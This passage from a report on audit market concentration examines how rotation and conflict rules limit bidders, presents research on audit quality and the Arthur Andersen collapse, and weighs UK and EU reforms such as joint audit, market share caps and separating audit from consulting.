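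That figure understates the importance of rotation, because companies have no reason to invite a firm that the law bars. Three of the Big Four gave the authority reliable data on this. Between them, they identified 82 tenders in which the rotation rules affected them, and rotation explained about 40% of the cases where they gave a reason for not bidding. When the authority included tenders to which the Big Four were not invited, rotation became their most common reason for not taking part.

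The firms gave these reasons themselves, and citing a conflict is a polite way to turn down a client. The authority often could not tell whether a firm had refused an invitation or had failed to make the shortlist. Even so, the reasons fit the rules well. The three challengers, which sell less consulting to large companies, rarely mentioned non-audit services. They more often said they lacked experience in the industry or a relationship with the company.

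Some firms choose not to bid. EY told the authority that it wanted a balanced set of audit clients, so that trouble in one industry would not hurt it too much. It added that the banking regulator would probably not want one firm to dominate the audits of retail banks. BDO said it considered which other firms were likely to bid and what relationships they already had with the company. Companies approached challengers in about 30% of the FTSE 350 tenders, and challengers submitted a proposal in fewer than 20%, so they made up for missing Big Four bidders only some of the time.

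### Is the choice adequate anyway?

KPMG pointed out that most companies holding a tender have at least three bidders, and argued that this rivalry is enough to drive quality and investment. It also said the authority had not justified departing from the view of the Competition Commission, a predecessor that found in 2013 that competition during tenders was strong. PwC said "competition is fierce" for large audits, and that reforms since then had made firms compete more on quality. The ACCA, a professional body for accountants, was unconvinced that the firms' range of services reduced choice significantly, and thought the audit committee should manage conflicts.

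The authority accepted that most companies had three bidders, but considered a quarter to be a substantial proportion. It also replied that the 2013 findings came before mandatory rotation and the tighter limits on services. This seems right, because rules that force a company to change auditor and disqualify firms that advise it can only shrink the list of candidates at a given tender, even if they make the winner more independent. The list may have shrunk further since, because EY, KPMG and PwC had just promised to stop selling non-essential services to companies they audit, which gives a company that values a firm's consulting even more reason not to appoint it as auditor.

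The ACCA argues more persuasively that a shortage of bidders often results from the company's own purchases from audit firms. Audit committees know years ahead when they will reach a 20-year limit, and a committee that keeps two or three firms free of banned work will have a choice when the time comes. But keeping a firm eligible means not using it for some of the work it may do best. Planning also can't make EY want another client in the same industry.

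The 25% figure also measures bidders rather than eligible firms. A firm free of conflicts may not bid because it expects to lose, and a firm that has a conflict on the day of the tender can bid and promise to resolve it. Most of the sampled companies said they were content with their choice. Investors were less satisfied, and told a parliamentary committee that where audit firms sell other services, a "choice of four can quickly become three or two".

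### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how rotation and conflicts combine. Suppose a company will consider only the Big Four and has to replace its incumbent, which leaves three firms. Suppose also that each of the three has a 40% chance of a conflict it cannot clear in time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k firms are eligible is then

P(k) = C(3, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4³⁻ᵏ,

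where C(3, k) is the number of ways to pick k firms out of three. These numbers are invented, and the 40% is not an estimate for any real company.

| Eligible firms | Independent conflicts | Conflicts that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 23.4% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 17.2% |

If conflicts arise independently at each firm, the company has at most one eligible firm 35.2% of the time. Most of that risk comes from rotation. If the company could keep its incumbent, which is already free of conflicts, it would always have at least one eligible firm, and it would have only one when all three others had conflicts, which happens 6.4% of the time.

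A company's conflicts with different audit firms are unlikely to be independent. A bank with subsidiaries in 60 countries and constant tax disputes will probably buy advice from several of the Big Four, while a chain of British shops may need little from any of them. The last column of the table assumes that half of companies are like the bank, with a 70% chance of a conflict at each firm, and half are like the shops, with a 10% chance. The average is still 40%, but the chance of having no eligible firm rises from 6.4% to 17.2%, and the chance that all three are eligible rises too. The market average can therefore look tolerable even when the most complex companies, whose audits matter most to investors, have hardly any choice.

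Good planning has the opposite effect. If the audit committee gives the consulting work to one firm to keep the other two eligible, conflicts at those two become much less likely.

The authority's data suggest that most companies are much better off than the one in the 40% example. Suppose every tender had started with three firms, and each had stayed out independently with the same probability p. For three to bid in 75% of tenders, (1 − p)³ must equal 0.75, which makes p about 9%. This is only a rough comparison, because many incumbents could bid again, some challengers took part, and firms had often agreed to clear their conflicts before bidding. But it means that companies should rarely have no eligible auditor, and that the shortage mostly leaves them with two candidates when they wanted three.

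### Investors in audit firms

Outside ownership is a newer source of conflicts. *Firms balance independence vs. private equity funding* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a growing number of private equity funds, which buy businesses to sell them later at a profit, have been making offers to accounting firms. These funds cannot buy an American audit firm outright, because certified public accountants must own a majority of any firm that performs audits (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*). Instead, they can use an alternative practice structure, in which accountants keep the audit firm and investors own a separate company that sells the tax and consulting services.

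The two businesses remain closely connected, and the SEC's Rule 2-01 defines an accounting firm broadly, to include its parents, subsidiaries and associated entities. The rule bars the firm from auditing any company that it has directly invested in or that has directly invested in it. If a private equity fund counts as an associated entity, the audit firm may be unable to audit the other companies the fund owns.

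Debt can have the same effect. Rule 2-01 bars a firm from borrowing from an audit client, with a few exceptions such as certain car loans and home mortgages. In August 2026 Baker Tilly, a fast-growing mid-sized American firm, dropped plans to borrow roughly $3 billion to refinance existing debt and pay a dividend, according to Accounting Today's *Baker Tilly calls off $3B debt deal* (2026). If the loan had gone ahead, Baker Tilly might have been unable to audit the lenders, depending on which part of its business borrowed the money.

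It is too early to know whether private equity will give companies more auditors to choose from or fewer. Outside investors can supply the money that challengers lack for technology and specialist staff. A challenger that grows this way may be able to audit larger companies but lose the right to audit some of them. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, was still consulting on new ethics guidance for firms backed by private equity in November 2026, and had earlier been considering how private equity and technology affect independence, according to Cohn (2026), in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*.

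### When auditors share what their AI finds

Auditors' own technology can also create conflicts. An AI tool that reads all of a client's transactions to look for misstatements may also reveal that the client pays its suppliers too early or holds too much stock. Managers would like to know this, but telling them starts to resemble consulting. After auditors asked for help with such cases, the FRC published guidance on 16 November 2026. The guidance adds no new requirements and does not ban the use of AI (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*).

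Whether sharing an insight with a company threatens the auditor's independence depends largely on where the insight came from. If an auditing standard requires the auditor to report something, such as a weakness in the company's financial controls, telling the audit committee is part of the audit and does not threaten independence. Insights from work that supports the audit opinion often need no formal review either. According to Umesh (2026) in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, the risk is greater when the auditor did the work for another purpose.

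The guidance sets out four threats. Managers might rely so heavily on the auditor's insights that the auditor effectively helps to run the company. The auditor might later have to check figures that its own advice had shaped. Regular tips on subjects unrelated to the audit might make the auditor look too close to management. And an auditor with proprietary technology that the client lacks might seem to be demonstrating it as a "basis for winning future work". Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, describes the guidance as a warning to firms not to overhype their AI to sell clients additional services.

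The guidance also covers auditors who give clients direct access to a tool to produce insights themselves. This could affect future tenders as well as current audits. If a Big Four firm installs an AI system that a company uses to prepare its accounts, the work probably falls under the ban on designing or implementing financial IT systems, which begins a year earlier than the other bans. The firm would have to finish the work well before it could take on the audit. If the company also needed the firm to keep running the system, the company would have to find another supplier first or look for a different auditor.

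## Does concentration make audits worse or the market fragile?

A company with only two bidders for its audit may still get an excellent auditor, so a shortage of auditors does not prove that audits are bad. Critics of the Big Four argue that firms with few rivals have less reason to do careful work. They also argue that the market could not cope with losing one of its four large suppliers, so regulators dare not punish any of them severely. The evidence on quality comes mostly from large statistical studies, while the evidence on fragility comes from a handful of scandals.

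### How researchers measure audit quality

Researchers cannot see directly whether an auditor let a misstatement through, so they rely on four main stand-ins.

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. If the error was material, the audit missed something important. In *Measuring audit quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) tested common measures of audit quality against specific allegations of bad auditing in 141 US enforcement releases and 153 class-action lawsuits. Restatements predicted all six of the most common allegations, and no other measure did as well. But restatements only capture errors that somebody later found, and they are rare. Doxey and colleagues find that fewer than 5% of US public companies' accounts have needed a material restatement in the years since 2007, and that the rate has been falling. They estimate the market value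 lost around these restatements at about 0.025% of the whole market's value per year. The falling rate is good news if companies are making fewer errors, but it could also mean that fewer errors are being found.

Discretionary accruals are harder to explain but available for nearly every company. A company's profit includes money it has earned but not yet received, and costs it has incurred but not yet paid. These accruals make up the difference between profit and cash flow, and managers have to estimate many of them. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from its sales and equipment, with a regression that in simplified form is

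accruals = a + b₁ × (change in sales − change in unpaid customer bills) + b₂ × property and equipment + e,

where every amount is a fraction of the previous year's total assets. The leftover e is the discretionary accrual. A large e in either direction suggests that managers used their estimates to move profit from one year to another, and that the auditor allowed it.

But e also picks up everything else the regression leaves out. Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang (2010), in *Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality*, report that its median size is 5.3% of assets for American listed companies. It seems very unlikely that half of these companies shift profits by at least that much every year, so most of the measure is probably noise. The measure can still show average differences in a big enough sample.

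The third measure is the going-concern opinion, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Researchers can compare these warnings with later bankruptcies, but the measure only covers how auditors treat companies in trouble. A warning can also scare off lenders and so help cause the failure it predicts.

Finally, regulators inspect a sample of audits. Inspectors judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, so they can fault an audit even when the accounts are correct. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* reports that regulators around the world found at least one deficiency in 292 of 836 inspected audits of listed companies, or 35%. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so this rate is a poor guide to the average audit.

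The measures overlap somewhat. Aobdia compared public measures of audit quality with confidential American inspection data, and Doxey and colleagues report that restatements were among the strongest predictors of poor audit work.

### What the main studies found

Much of the American research compares cities, which makes sense if companies hire local auditors. An earlier study that Kallapur and colleagues cite found that 82% of clients used an audit office in their own metropolitan area. A company in a city where only two large firms have offices may therefore have less practical choice than one in New York.

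Kallapur and colleagues calculated each American city's HHI from audit fees, using 27,756 yearly observations of companies from 2000 to 2006. Companies in more concentrated cities had smaller discretionary accruals, which suggests better audits, but the effect was small. Among the 40 cities where every large firm had an office, the HHI averaged 0.315 in the less populous ones and 0.245 in the most populous. By the study's main estimate, a difference of that size is associated with discretionary accruals that are smaller by about 0.26% of assets. Audit fees also tended to be somewhat higher in concentrated cities, so companies there may have paid more for slightly better audits.

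Audit quality could itself cause concentration, since a good auditor attracts clients and gains a larger share of its city's market. Kallapur and colleagues tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in concentration that quality should not affect, and their result held.

*Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (Newton, Wang and Wilkins, 2013) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, finding more restatements due to accounting failures in cities where auditors faced more competition. A plausible reason is that companies can only shop for a lenient auditor if they have several to choose from. *Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) found that some companies manage to replace an auditor who might criticise their financial controls with one who will not, and that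 this happens mainly in competitive markets.

But Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, found the opposite in American cities from 2003 to 2009. They studied companies that needed a boost from discretionary accruals to reach stock analysts' profit forecasts, such as a company with a profit of 98 cents a share before the boost and a forecast of $1.00. In concentrated cities, these companies were more likely to meet or beat the forecast. Among all companies with analysts' forecasts, those in concentrated cities were also more likely to beat the forecast narrowly than to miss it narrowly. The researchers suspect that dominant auditors become complacent and go easier on their clients.

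Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, compared markets in 42 countries, using 55,408 yearly observations of Big Four clients from 1999 to 2007. They measured the large firms' total share of the market separately from how unevenly those firms divided it, whereas an ordinary HHI combines the two. Where the large firms had a bigger total share, their clients had smaller accruals and reported losses more readily, both of which suggest stricter audits. Where one or two of the large firms dominated the others, clients had larger accruals and reported losses less readily.

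Both effects were modest. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of total share went with accruals about 10% smaller, and the same move in unevenness went with accruals about 4% larger. In uneven markets, the smallest of the large firms did no better than the market leader, so the problem does not seem to come from one complacent firm.

The strongest recent study, *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market* (Ciconte and Kitto, 2020; final version November 2025), uses confidential records that earlier researchers did not have, covering the Big Four's audits of American public companies from 2008 to 2016. The study measures competition by whether unusually high profits last, because an office that earns them one year should lose them the next if rivals can easily take its clients. In many offices the profits persisted, which suggests weak competition. These offices also spent fewer hours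 on their audits, but the audits were of higher quality.

Ciconte and Kitto are cautious about what caused this. In an interview quoted in Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, Ciconte said the auditors with persistent profits "are just providing better audits", using skills that competitors cannot easily copy. If so, good auditing protects an office from competition, and the study does not show that a lack of competition improves auditing.

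### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kallapur and colleagues measured the average size of discretionary accruals, while Boone and colleagues looked at companies with a strong reason to inflate profit slightly. An auditor could keep discretionary accruals small at most clients and still let one add the two cents a share it needs to meet a forecast. That auditor would score well on the first measure despite doing badly on the second.

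The HHI also doesn't capture the distinction that Francis and colleagues found important. Suppose four large firms each have 20% of a market and many tiny firms share the rest. The HHI is about 0.16. It rises to about 0.20 if each large firm grows to 22.5%, or if the four keep their combined 80% but split it 35, 20, 15 and 10. Francis and colleagues' results suggest that audits would get better in the first case and worse in the second. A study that uses only the HHI could therefore find either result, depending on how the cities in its sample differ.

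The cross-country and city studies also compare different things. Francis and colleagues controlled for each country's average, so their results come mainly from differences between industries and years within a country. The city studies compare cities under the same national laws, but those cities have different kinds of companies.

Theory does not settle the matter either. In a model that Kallapur and colleagues cite, competition makes each client less profitable, so an auditor has less to lose by upsetting one. But competition also makes it easier for an upset client to leave. Either effect can be larger, depending on the market. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* suggests that the results may conflict because nobody can observe competition directly.

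This evidence leaves two gaps that matter for policy. Both Kallapur and colleagues and Francis and colleagues left out banks and other financial companies because accrual models do not work well for them, yet large banks are among the companies with the least choice of auditor. The studies also compare existing levels of concentration, and Kallapur and colleagues say they cannot predict what would happen if another large audit firm disappeared.

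### Do the largest firms do better audits?

Audits look better where the Big Four have a larger share, possibly because the four audit better than their smaller rivals. Inspectors give them better grades. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), 79% of the 116 inspected audits were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. The figure was at least 89% for each of the Big Four, 50% for BDO for the second year running, and 46% for firms outside the largest six, up from 38%. Three audits in the sample needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before.

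The 46% comes from 13 audits, and the FRC inspects different small firms each year, so a rise of eight points means little. The gap between the Big Four and BDO has lasted longer and is harder to dismiss. It also does not seem to result from which audits the FRC chose to inspect. This year the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between these and the higher-risk ones.

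Smaller firms score as well as the largest on simpler audits. Professional bodies inspect the same firms' audits of private companies, charities and pension schemes, and rated 92% of them good or generally acceptable in both groups. The FRC thinks the size and complexity of the audits may partly explain why smaller firms do much worse in its own inspections. It seems smaller firms can audit well but struggle with the difficult audits for which large companies most need an alternative to the Big Four.

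American inspections show a similar gap. The table gives the percentage of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figures come from Ho and Flook and from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*.

| Inspection year | Big Four | BDO | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | | |
| 2021 | 16% | | |
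| 2022 | 26% | | |
| 2023 | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% | 33% |

The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, then fell by more than two-thirds by 2025. There were four large firms the whole time and their combined market share hardly moved, so concentration cannot explain either change. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

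The Big Four's advantage looks less certain when researchers measure it by restatements, because the four do not audit a random set of companies. Suppose 2% of well-run companies and 10% of badly run ones have to restate their accounts, whoever audits them. If 90% of a large firm's clients are well run, its restatement rate is 2.8%. If only half of a small firm's clients are well run, its rate is 6%. The small firm's rate is more than twice as high, even though the example assumes that both firms are equally skilled.

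When Li, McNichols and Raghunandan (2025) tried to correct for the way clients and auditors choose each other, the benefit of having a Big Four auditor weakened or vanished, both for serious restatements and for serious exchanges with the SEC about a company's accounts. Minutti Meza likewise points to earlier studies in which the link between an auditor's size and its quality may have other causes.

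These results may be compatible with the inspectors' grades. Inspectors grade the auditor's work, while a restatement requires both a mistake in the accounts and an auditor who missed it. If most large companies' accounts are sound, gathering too little audit evidence will usually not lead to a restatement. The Big Four probably do more thorough work on complex audits, but it is much less clear how many wrong accounts this prevents.

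### How Arthur Andersen collapsed

The complaint that the audit market is fragile starts with Arthur Andersen. Its client Enron, then the seventh-largest company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Andersen had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, according to a commentator quoted by the Competition and Markets Authority.

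In January 2002 Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. Kallapur and colleagues cite a study of how investors reacted, which found that share prices fell more for clients of Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron, than for the firm's other clients. Investors apparently doubted the local office more than the firm as a whole.

Prosecutors could have charged only the people involved, but in March they charged the firm itself with obstructing justice. Clients were already leaving, and many more followed. Andersen's member firms in other countries began joining its rivals, and most of the British firm went to Deloitte. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed American companies. A firm of that size could easily have survived the sentence, a $500,000 fine and probation, but not the loss of its clients and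 its right to audit public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then Andersen's audit business was gone.

The market coped with Andersen's collapse better than one might expect. More than a thousand listed American companies found new auditors within months. Nearly nine in ten went to one of the four remaining large firms, according to a 2003 study by the US General Accounting Office. Many of Andersen's partners and staff moved to the same firms, so their skills were still available.

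But companies had less choice afterwards. *Have second tier auditors impacted auditor concentration* cites research showing that the four largest companies in an industry became more likely to share auditors after the collapse. Francis and colleagues found that their index of how unevenly the large firms divided their clients hardly changed, averaging 0.63 before 2002 and 0.66 from then on. But an index like this is a poor measure of how many audit firms an individual company can still choose from.

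### Can a regulator punish one of four firms?

If a regulator destroyed one of the Big Four, only three would remain. The firms know this, so a threat to ban one outright may not be credible, and a firm that does not believe the threat has less reason to follow the rules. The Competition and Markets Authority listed a lack of resilience among the market's deep-seated problems. Three cases since Andersen's collapse show how far authorities have been willing to go.

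In 2005 American prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG's US firm, which admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. They charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if it met certain conditions. KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and gave up part of its tax business. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

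The agreement with KPMG is the best evidence that the authorities have held back to save a large audit firm. Still, prosecutors were starting to make similar agreements with companies in many industries, including ones with plenty of competitors. They had learned from Andersen's collapse that charging any firm that depends on its reputation might destroy it. They might have spared KPMG even if there had been ten large audit firms, though having only four surely made the decision easier.

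Germany went further with EY, which had for years approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public interest entities for two years. EY could keep its existing clients, so the ban hurt one of the Big Four without leaving hundreds of companies in need of an auditor.

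Such a ban also leaves other companies with fewer auditors to choose from. If a German company had to replace KPMG under mandatory rotation while EY could not accept new clients, its only Big Four options were Deloitte and PwC. A conflict of interest at either firm would have left only one. The ban was also slow, coming almost three years after Wirecard failed.

Chinese authorities imposed the harshest of the three penalties in September 2024. They suspended PwC's mainland Chinese firm for six months, closed its Guangzhou branch and ordered it to pay about 441 million yuan ($62 million). PwC had approved the accounts of Evergrande, a property developer that had inflated its revenue by roughly $80 billion over two years. Dozens of listed clients, many of them state-owned, had already left PwC before the suspension. The firm survived and could resume work in March 2025.

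This shows that a government can suspend one of the Big Four without the audit market breaking down. But China is an unusually easy place to do so. Francis and colleagues found that the large international firms audited only 17% of listed companies there in the years up to 2007, the lowest share of the 42 countries they studied. That figure is old, but China still has large domestic firms that audit many listed companies. If a British regulator suspended PwC for six months, PwC's clients would have far fewer firms to choose from.

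Companies can punish a bad auditor by leaving it. Clients abandoned PwC in China, and EY lost several prominent German clients after Wirecard. But poor inspection grades seem to have much less effect than a public scandal. The Competition and Markets Authority observed that KPMG's share of the UK market held steady even while its inspection results were poor.

Few companies switch auditor in any given year, so market shares would change slowly even if every audit committee read the grades. But committees may care more about other things. Doxey and colleagues asked 17 American audit committee members to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. A record of accurate opinions and good communication swayed them most, and regulators' inspection results mattered less. In separate interviews, 19 out of 20 committee members said that audit quality was generally strong, which would make a bad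 grade easier to dismiss.

### How much to worry about quality and fragility

There is little evidence that audits are bad because four firms do most of the important ones. Most of these studies find equal or better quality where the large firms face less competition, though the effects are small and the causes uncertain. The exception to watch for is a market where one or two of the four pull far ahead of the others. Britain and the United States were among the countries in Francis and colleagues' sample where the four split the market most evenly, and their shares of FTSE 350 audit fees are still close to equal. Boone and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution, because inspectors and restatements tend to miss small boosts to profit.

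Fragility seems the more serious concern, though the evidence consists of a few cases. A company that has to replace its auditor and will consider only the four largest firms has three candidates. If each firm independently stays out of 9% of tenders, which roughly fits the Competition and Markets Authority's data on bidding, the company gets fewer than two bidders about 2% of the time. If one of the four firms disappeared, the company would have two candidates and would get fewer than two bidders about 17% of the time. For a complex company with a 40% chance of a conflict at each firm, the risk would rise from 35% to 64%. Many of these companies would then not have the two candidates they must present, and would need an exemption or a less experienced auditor.

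Regulators have punished large audit firms, but every penalty since 2002 has left the firm in business. Nobody has seen what would happen if a country like Britain lost one of its four large audit firms. Andersen's clients found new auditors quickly, but they had four large firms left to choose from, and most did not yet face mandatory rotation or today's limits on consulting by auditors.

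## What have regulators tried, and what came of it?

Britain and the EU have spent more than a decade trying to loosen the ties between large companies and their auditors. They required companies to put their audits out to tender and to change auditors. British officials also considered requiring two auditors per company, capping the Big Four's market share and separating audit from consulting. The United States has studied the same concentration but taken little action.

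### Forced tendering and rotation

The UK Competition Commission investigated the audit market from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that auditors tended to side with a company's executives over its shareholders. Under its order, which took effect in January 2015, FTSE 350 companies had to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years, and only the audit committee could negotiate the fee. The EU's 2014 reform, in force from June 2016, also required companies to change auditors eventually.

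Companies started changing auditors more often. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, FTSE 350 companies held about 43 audit tenders a year from 2013 to 2018, up from about ten a year between 2007 and 2011. When the existing auditor bid, it lost about half the time. The share of FTSE 350 companies whose auditor had served for five years or less rose from 22% in 2012 to 47% in 2017. Most companies thought they had benefited from the change.

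The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the rules on tendering and conflicts had eased some earlier concerns but made the lack of choice worse. Audit work mostly moved from one Big Four firm to another, and the four firms' share of FTSE 350 audits rose from 95% in 2011 to 97% in 2017.

Rotation's defenders can reply that it is mainly meant to stop auditors getting too comfortable with their clients, which it can do even if another Big Four firm takes over. Two parliamentary committees criticised KPMG's "long and complacent tenure" at Carillion, a construction and services company whose collapse in 2018 prompted most of the later reform proposals. Rotation also gave challenger firms some openings. Greg Simpson, head of audit at Forvis Mazars, told Crump, a journalist writing in the ACCA's magazine, that it had let mid-sized firms compete for audits "we otherwise wouldn't have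 been invited to".

In 2019 the House of Commons business committee proposed a single seven-year term for auditors, which would make companies change auditor nearly three times as often as the 20-year limit did. The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that this might reduce familiarity between auditors and their clients. But it doubted that the change would help challenger firms much, because it expected their limited capacity to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of tenders.

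### Joint audit

In a joint audit, two firms divide the detailed work, and both examine the most important judgements, such as whether the company can survive the coming year. They review each other's work and sign one opinion. Under UK law they are jointly and severally liable, so if both were negligent and caused the same loss, the company could claim all of it from either firm. A joint audit can give a challenger firm experience of a large audit without running it alone.

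France has required joint audits of large companies for about 50 years, and since 2011 its regulator has also required the two firms to split the work in a reasonably balanced way. According to figures EY gave the Competition and Markets Authority, two Big Four firms audited 44% of the companies in the SBF 120, an index of large French companies, and the other 56% had at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. In Britain at the time, 97% of FTSE 350 companies had a Big Four firm as their only auditor.

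However, Mazars accounts for most of the French difference. Only 18 of the 120 companies had appointed a firm other than Mazars or the Big Four, so for about 49 of the 67, the firm from outside the Big Four was Mazars. A fifth credible competitor is still worth having, particularly for a company that has to replace its auditor, but the French experience is weaker evidence that joint audit would help BDO, Grant Thornton and several other challengers.

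Denmark also used to require joint audits but abandoned them, citing unnecessarily high costs. Opponents of joint audit often mention this, but the Competition and Markets Authority pointed out that the academic paper they quoted had found no higher costs in Denmark. Denmark had also never required a balanced split of the work, so the second firm could have had only a small role.

#### The British proposal

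In 2019, the Competition and Markets Authority recommended joint audit for most of the FTSE 350, with at least one challenger in each pair of auditors. Each firm would receive at least 30% of the fee. Companies would appoint their second auditor no later than their next tender, so the change would take up to ten years. The authority estimated that challengers' audit revenue would never need to grow by more than 5–10% a year.

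The proposal exempted the largest and most complex companies, since even BDO and Grant Thornton admitted that they could not yet audit them jointly. The authority had first suggested that these companies hire two Big Four firms. It dropped the idea because a company would have to replace both firms at rotation and could choose only from the other two. Instead, the regulator could appoint a challenger to review the audit before the auditor signed it. Investment trusts and other very simple businesses were also exempt, as was any company that made a challenger its only auditor.

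The most common objection to joint audit is that both firms could miss a problem, because neither examines everything in detail. French audit committee chairs and the French regulator disagreed, because the firms plan the work together, review each other's findings and regularly swap the parts they audit. The Competition and Markets Authority was struck that people who had used joint audits were much more positive about them than people who had not. The users may have been defending a system they were used to, though, and the authority found that academic studies of audit quality had mixed results. Joint audit probably does not make audits much worse, but there is little evidence that it makes them better.

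Joint audits would almost certainly cost more. Academic studies suggest an increase of 25–50%, which would raise the cost of a £4 million audit to £5–6 million. A comparison of French and British companies found that French fees were up to 28% higher relative to revenue. The authority's review of audit plans suggested that the firms would duplicate only 5–10% of the work, but it called this a lower bound because senior staff do much of the duplicated work. It thought more choice and a less fragile market were worth the extra cost.

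BEIS's *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (2021), the business department's summary of a consultation on the plan, shows that most respondents opposed joint audit. They worried about quality, cost and what would happen if the two firms disagreed. Most also wanted changes to the liability rules, because a large firm might have to pay for a small partner's mistakes if that partner ran out of money. The authority had replied that French firms managed under the same kind of liability, and that UK law already lets auditors limit their liability by contract if shareholders agree.

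Even complete success would have left the market concentrated. The Competition and Markets Authority expected challengers to have at least 10–12% of FTSE 350 audit fees after ten years. If challengers had 12% and the Big Four split the other 88% equally, the Big Four's shares alone would produce an HHI of 4 × 22² = 1,936, above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The bigger gain would have been a fifth or sixth firm able to take on large audits if one of the four collapsed.

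### Shared audits and market share caps

The main alternatives to joint audit also aimed to give challengers more large clients, but they divided the responsibility differently.

| | Joint audit | Shared audit | Market share cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the challenger audits | Part of the company, plus a review of the whole | Part of the company, such as some subsidiaries | The whole of some companies |
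| Who signs the opinion on the group | Both firms | The lead firm | The challenger |
| Who is liable for the group audit | Both firms | The lead firm | The challenger |

Deloitte favoured shared audit because one firm would oversee everything and the challenger would not have to take on liability for the whole audit. The Competition and Markets Authority thought this would leave challengers in a junior role, where they would learn little about the hardest parts of an audit and would not change audit committees' opinion of them.

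The UK government's 2021 white paper, *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance*, proposed a "managed shared audit", in which a FTSE 350 company would give a challenger firm a meaningful share of its subsidiary audits unless it already had a challenger as its main auditor. In 2022 ministers said they would legislate for this and keep a market share cap in reserve. Neither became law, so there are no results to show whether managed shared audit works.

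A cap would limit the Big Four's share of FTSE 350 audits and reserve the rest for challengers. The Commons business committee suggested one in 2019. BDO thought it would change the market fastest, and even KPMG preferred a temporary cap to joint audit. The Competition and Markets Authority feared that the Big Four would keep their best clients and give up the riskiest or least profitable ones. Companies under the cap would lose the right to choose a Big Four firm, and some challengers might have to take on audits too difficult for them.

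Supporters replied that a cap could work sooner than joint audit. The authority found this inconsistent with complaints that challengers lacked the capacity for joint audits, since a firm that could not handle half of an audit was unlikely to have the capacity for a whole one. It argued that a cap could reach its target quickly only if challengers took on the simpler audits near the bottom of the FTSE 350.

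Even without a cap, the Big Four have shed many smaller clients, and challengers now have a far larger share of FTSE 350 audits than of the fees. A cap on the number of audits could therefore look successful without giving the largest companies any new auditor to choose from. A cap on fees would avoid that problem, but would push challengers towards the audits they are least ready to do.

### Separating audit from consulting

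At most large accounting firms, the audit practice is smaller and less profitable than the rest of the business. If partners share one pool of profits, an audit partner's income depends partly on how much consulting the firm sells. The Competition and Markets Authority therefore recommended an operational split inside each of the Big Four. The audit practice would have its own chief executive, accounts and largely independent board, and its partners could not share in consulting profits. It could still use the firm's tax or valuation specialists but would have to pay a market price for them.

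The FRC put a version of this into effect without a new law. In 2020 it published principles for operational separation and asked the Big Four to comply by June 2024. These are softer than the authority's proposal, since under them payments to audit partners should not "persistently" exceed the audit practice's contribution to profits.

Critics of separating audit from consulting said that there was little evidence that consulting was harming audits, and that separation could be expensive and make it harder to attract good staff. The authority responded to the second objection by keeping both businesses in one firm. The first is still harder to answer. The Big Four's inspection grades have improved greatly since 2018, when the FRC called the quality of KPMG's audits unacceptable, but in those years the FRC also supervised the firms more closely and the firms invested heavily. American inspection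 results for the Big Four improved sharply too, although the United States did not require an operational split. Separation may have helped, but the better grades are not good evidence that it did.

Separating audit from consulting within a firm also does little for choice, because the conflicts of the whole firm still count. A complete break-up would have to be international to solve this. The Competition and Markets Authority pointed out that if a British audit-only firm stayed in its international network, it still could not audit a bank that took tax advice from the network's Irish firm. EY's experience suggests how hard an international split is. In 2023 it dropped a plan to divide its global network into audit and consulting businesses after its American firm objected.

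### Help for smaller firms

The FRC's Scalebox programme helps audit firms that have few public interest entity (PIE) clients or want their first. According to Crump, these firms receive feedback on the quality of their audits and guidance on their systems and controls. In September 2025 the FRC announced another scheme, Scalebox-SoQM, for smaller PIE auditors that commit to improving their quality management. These auditors may face fewer formal inspections and lighter supervision in 2026 and 2027 to give them time to grow.

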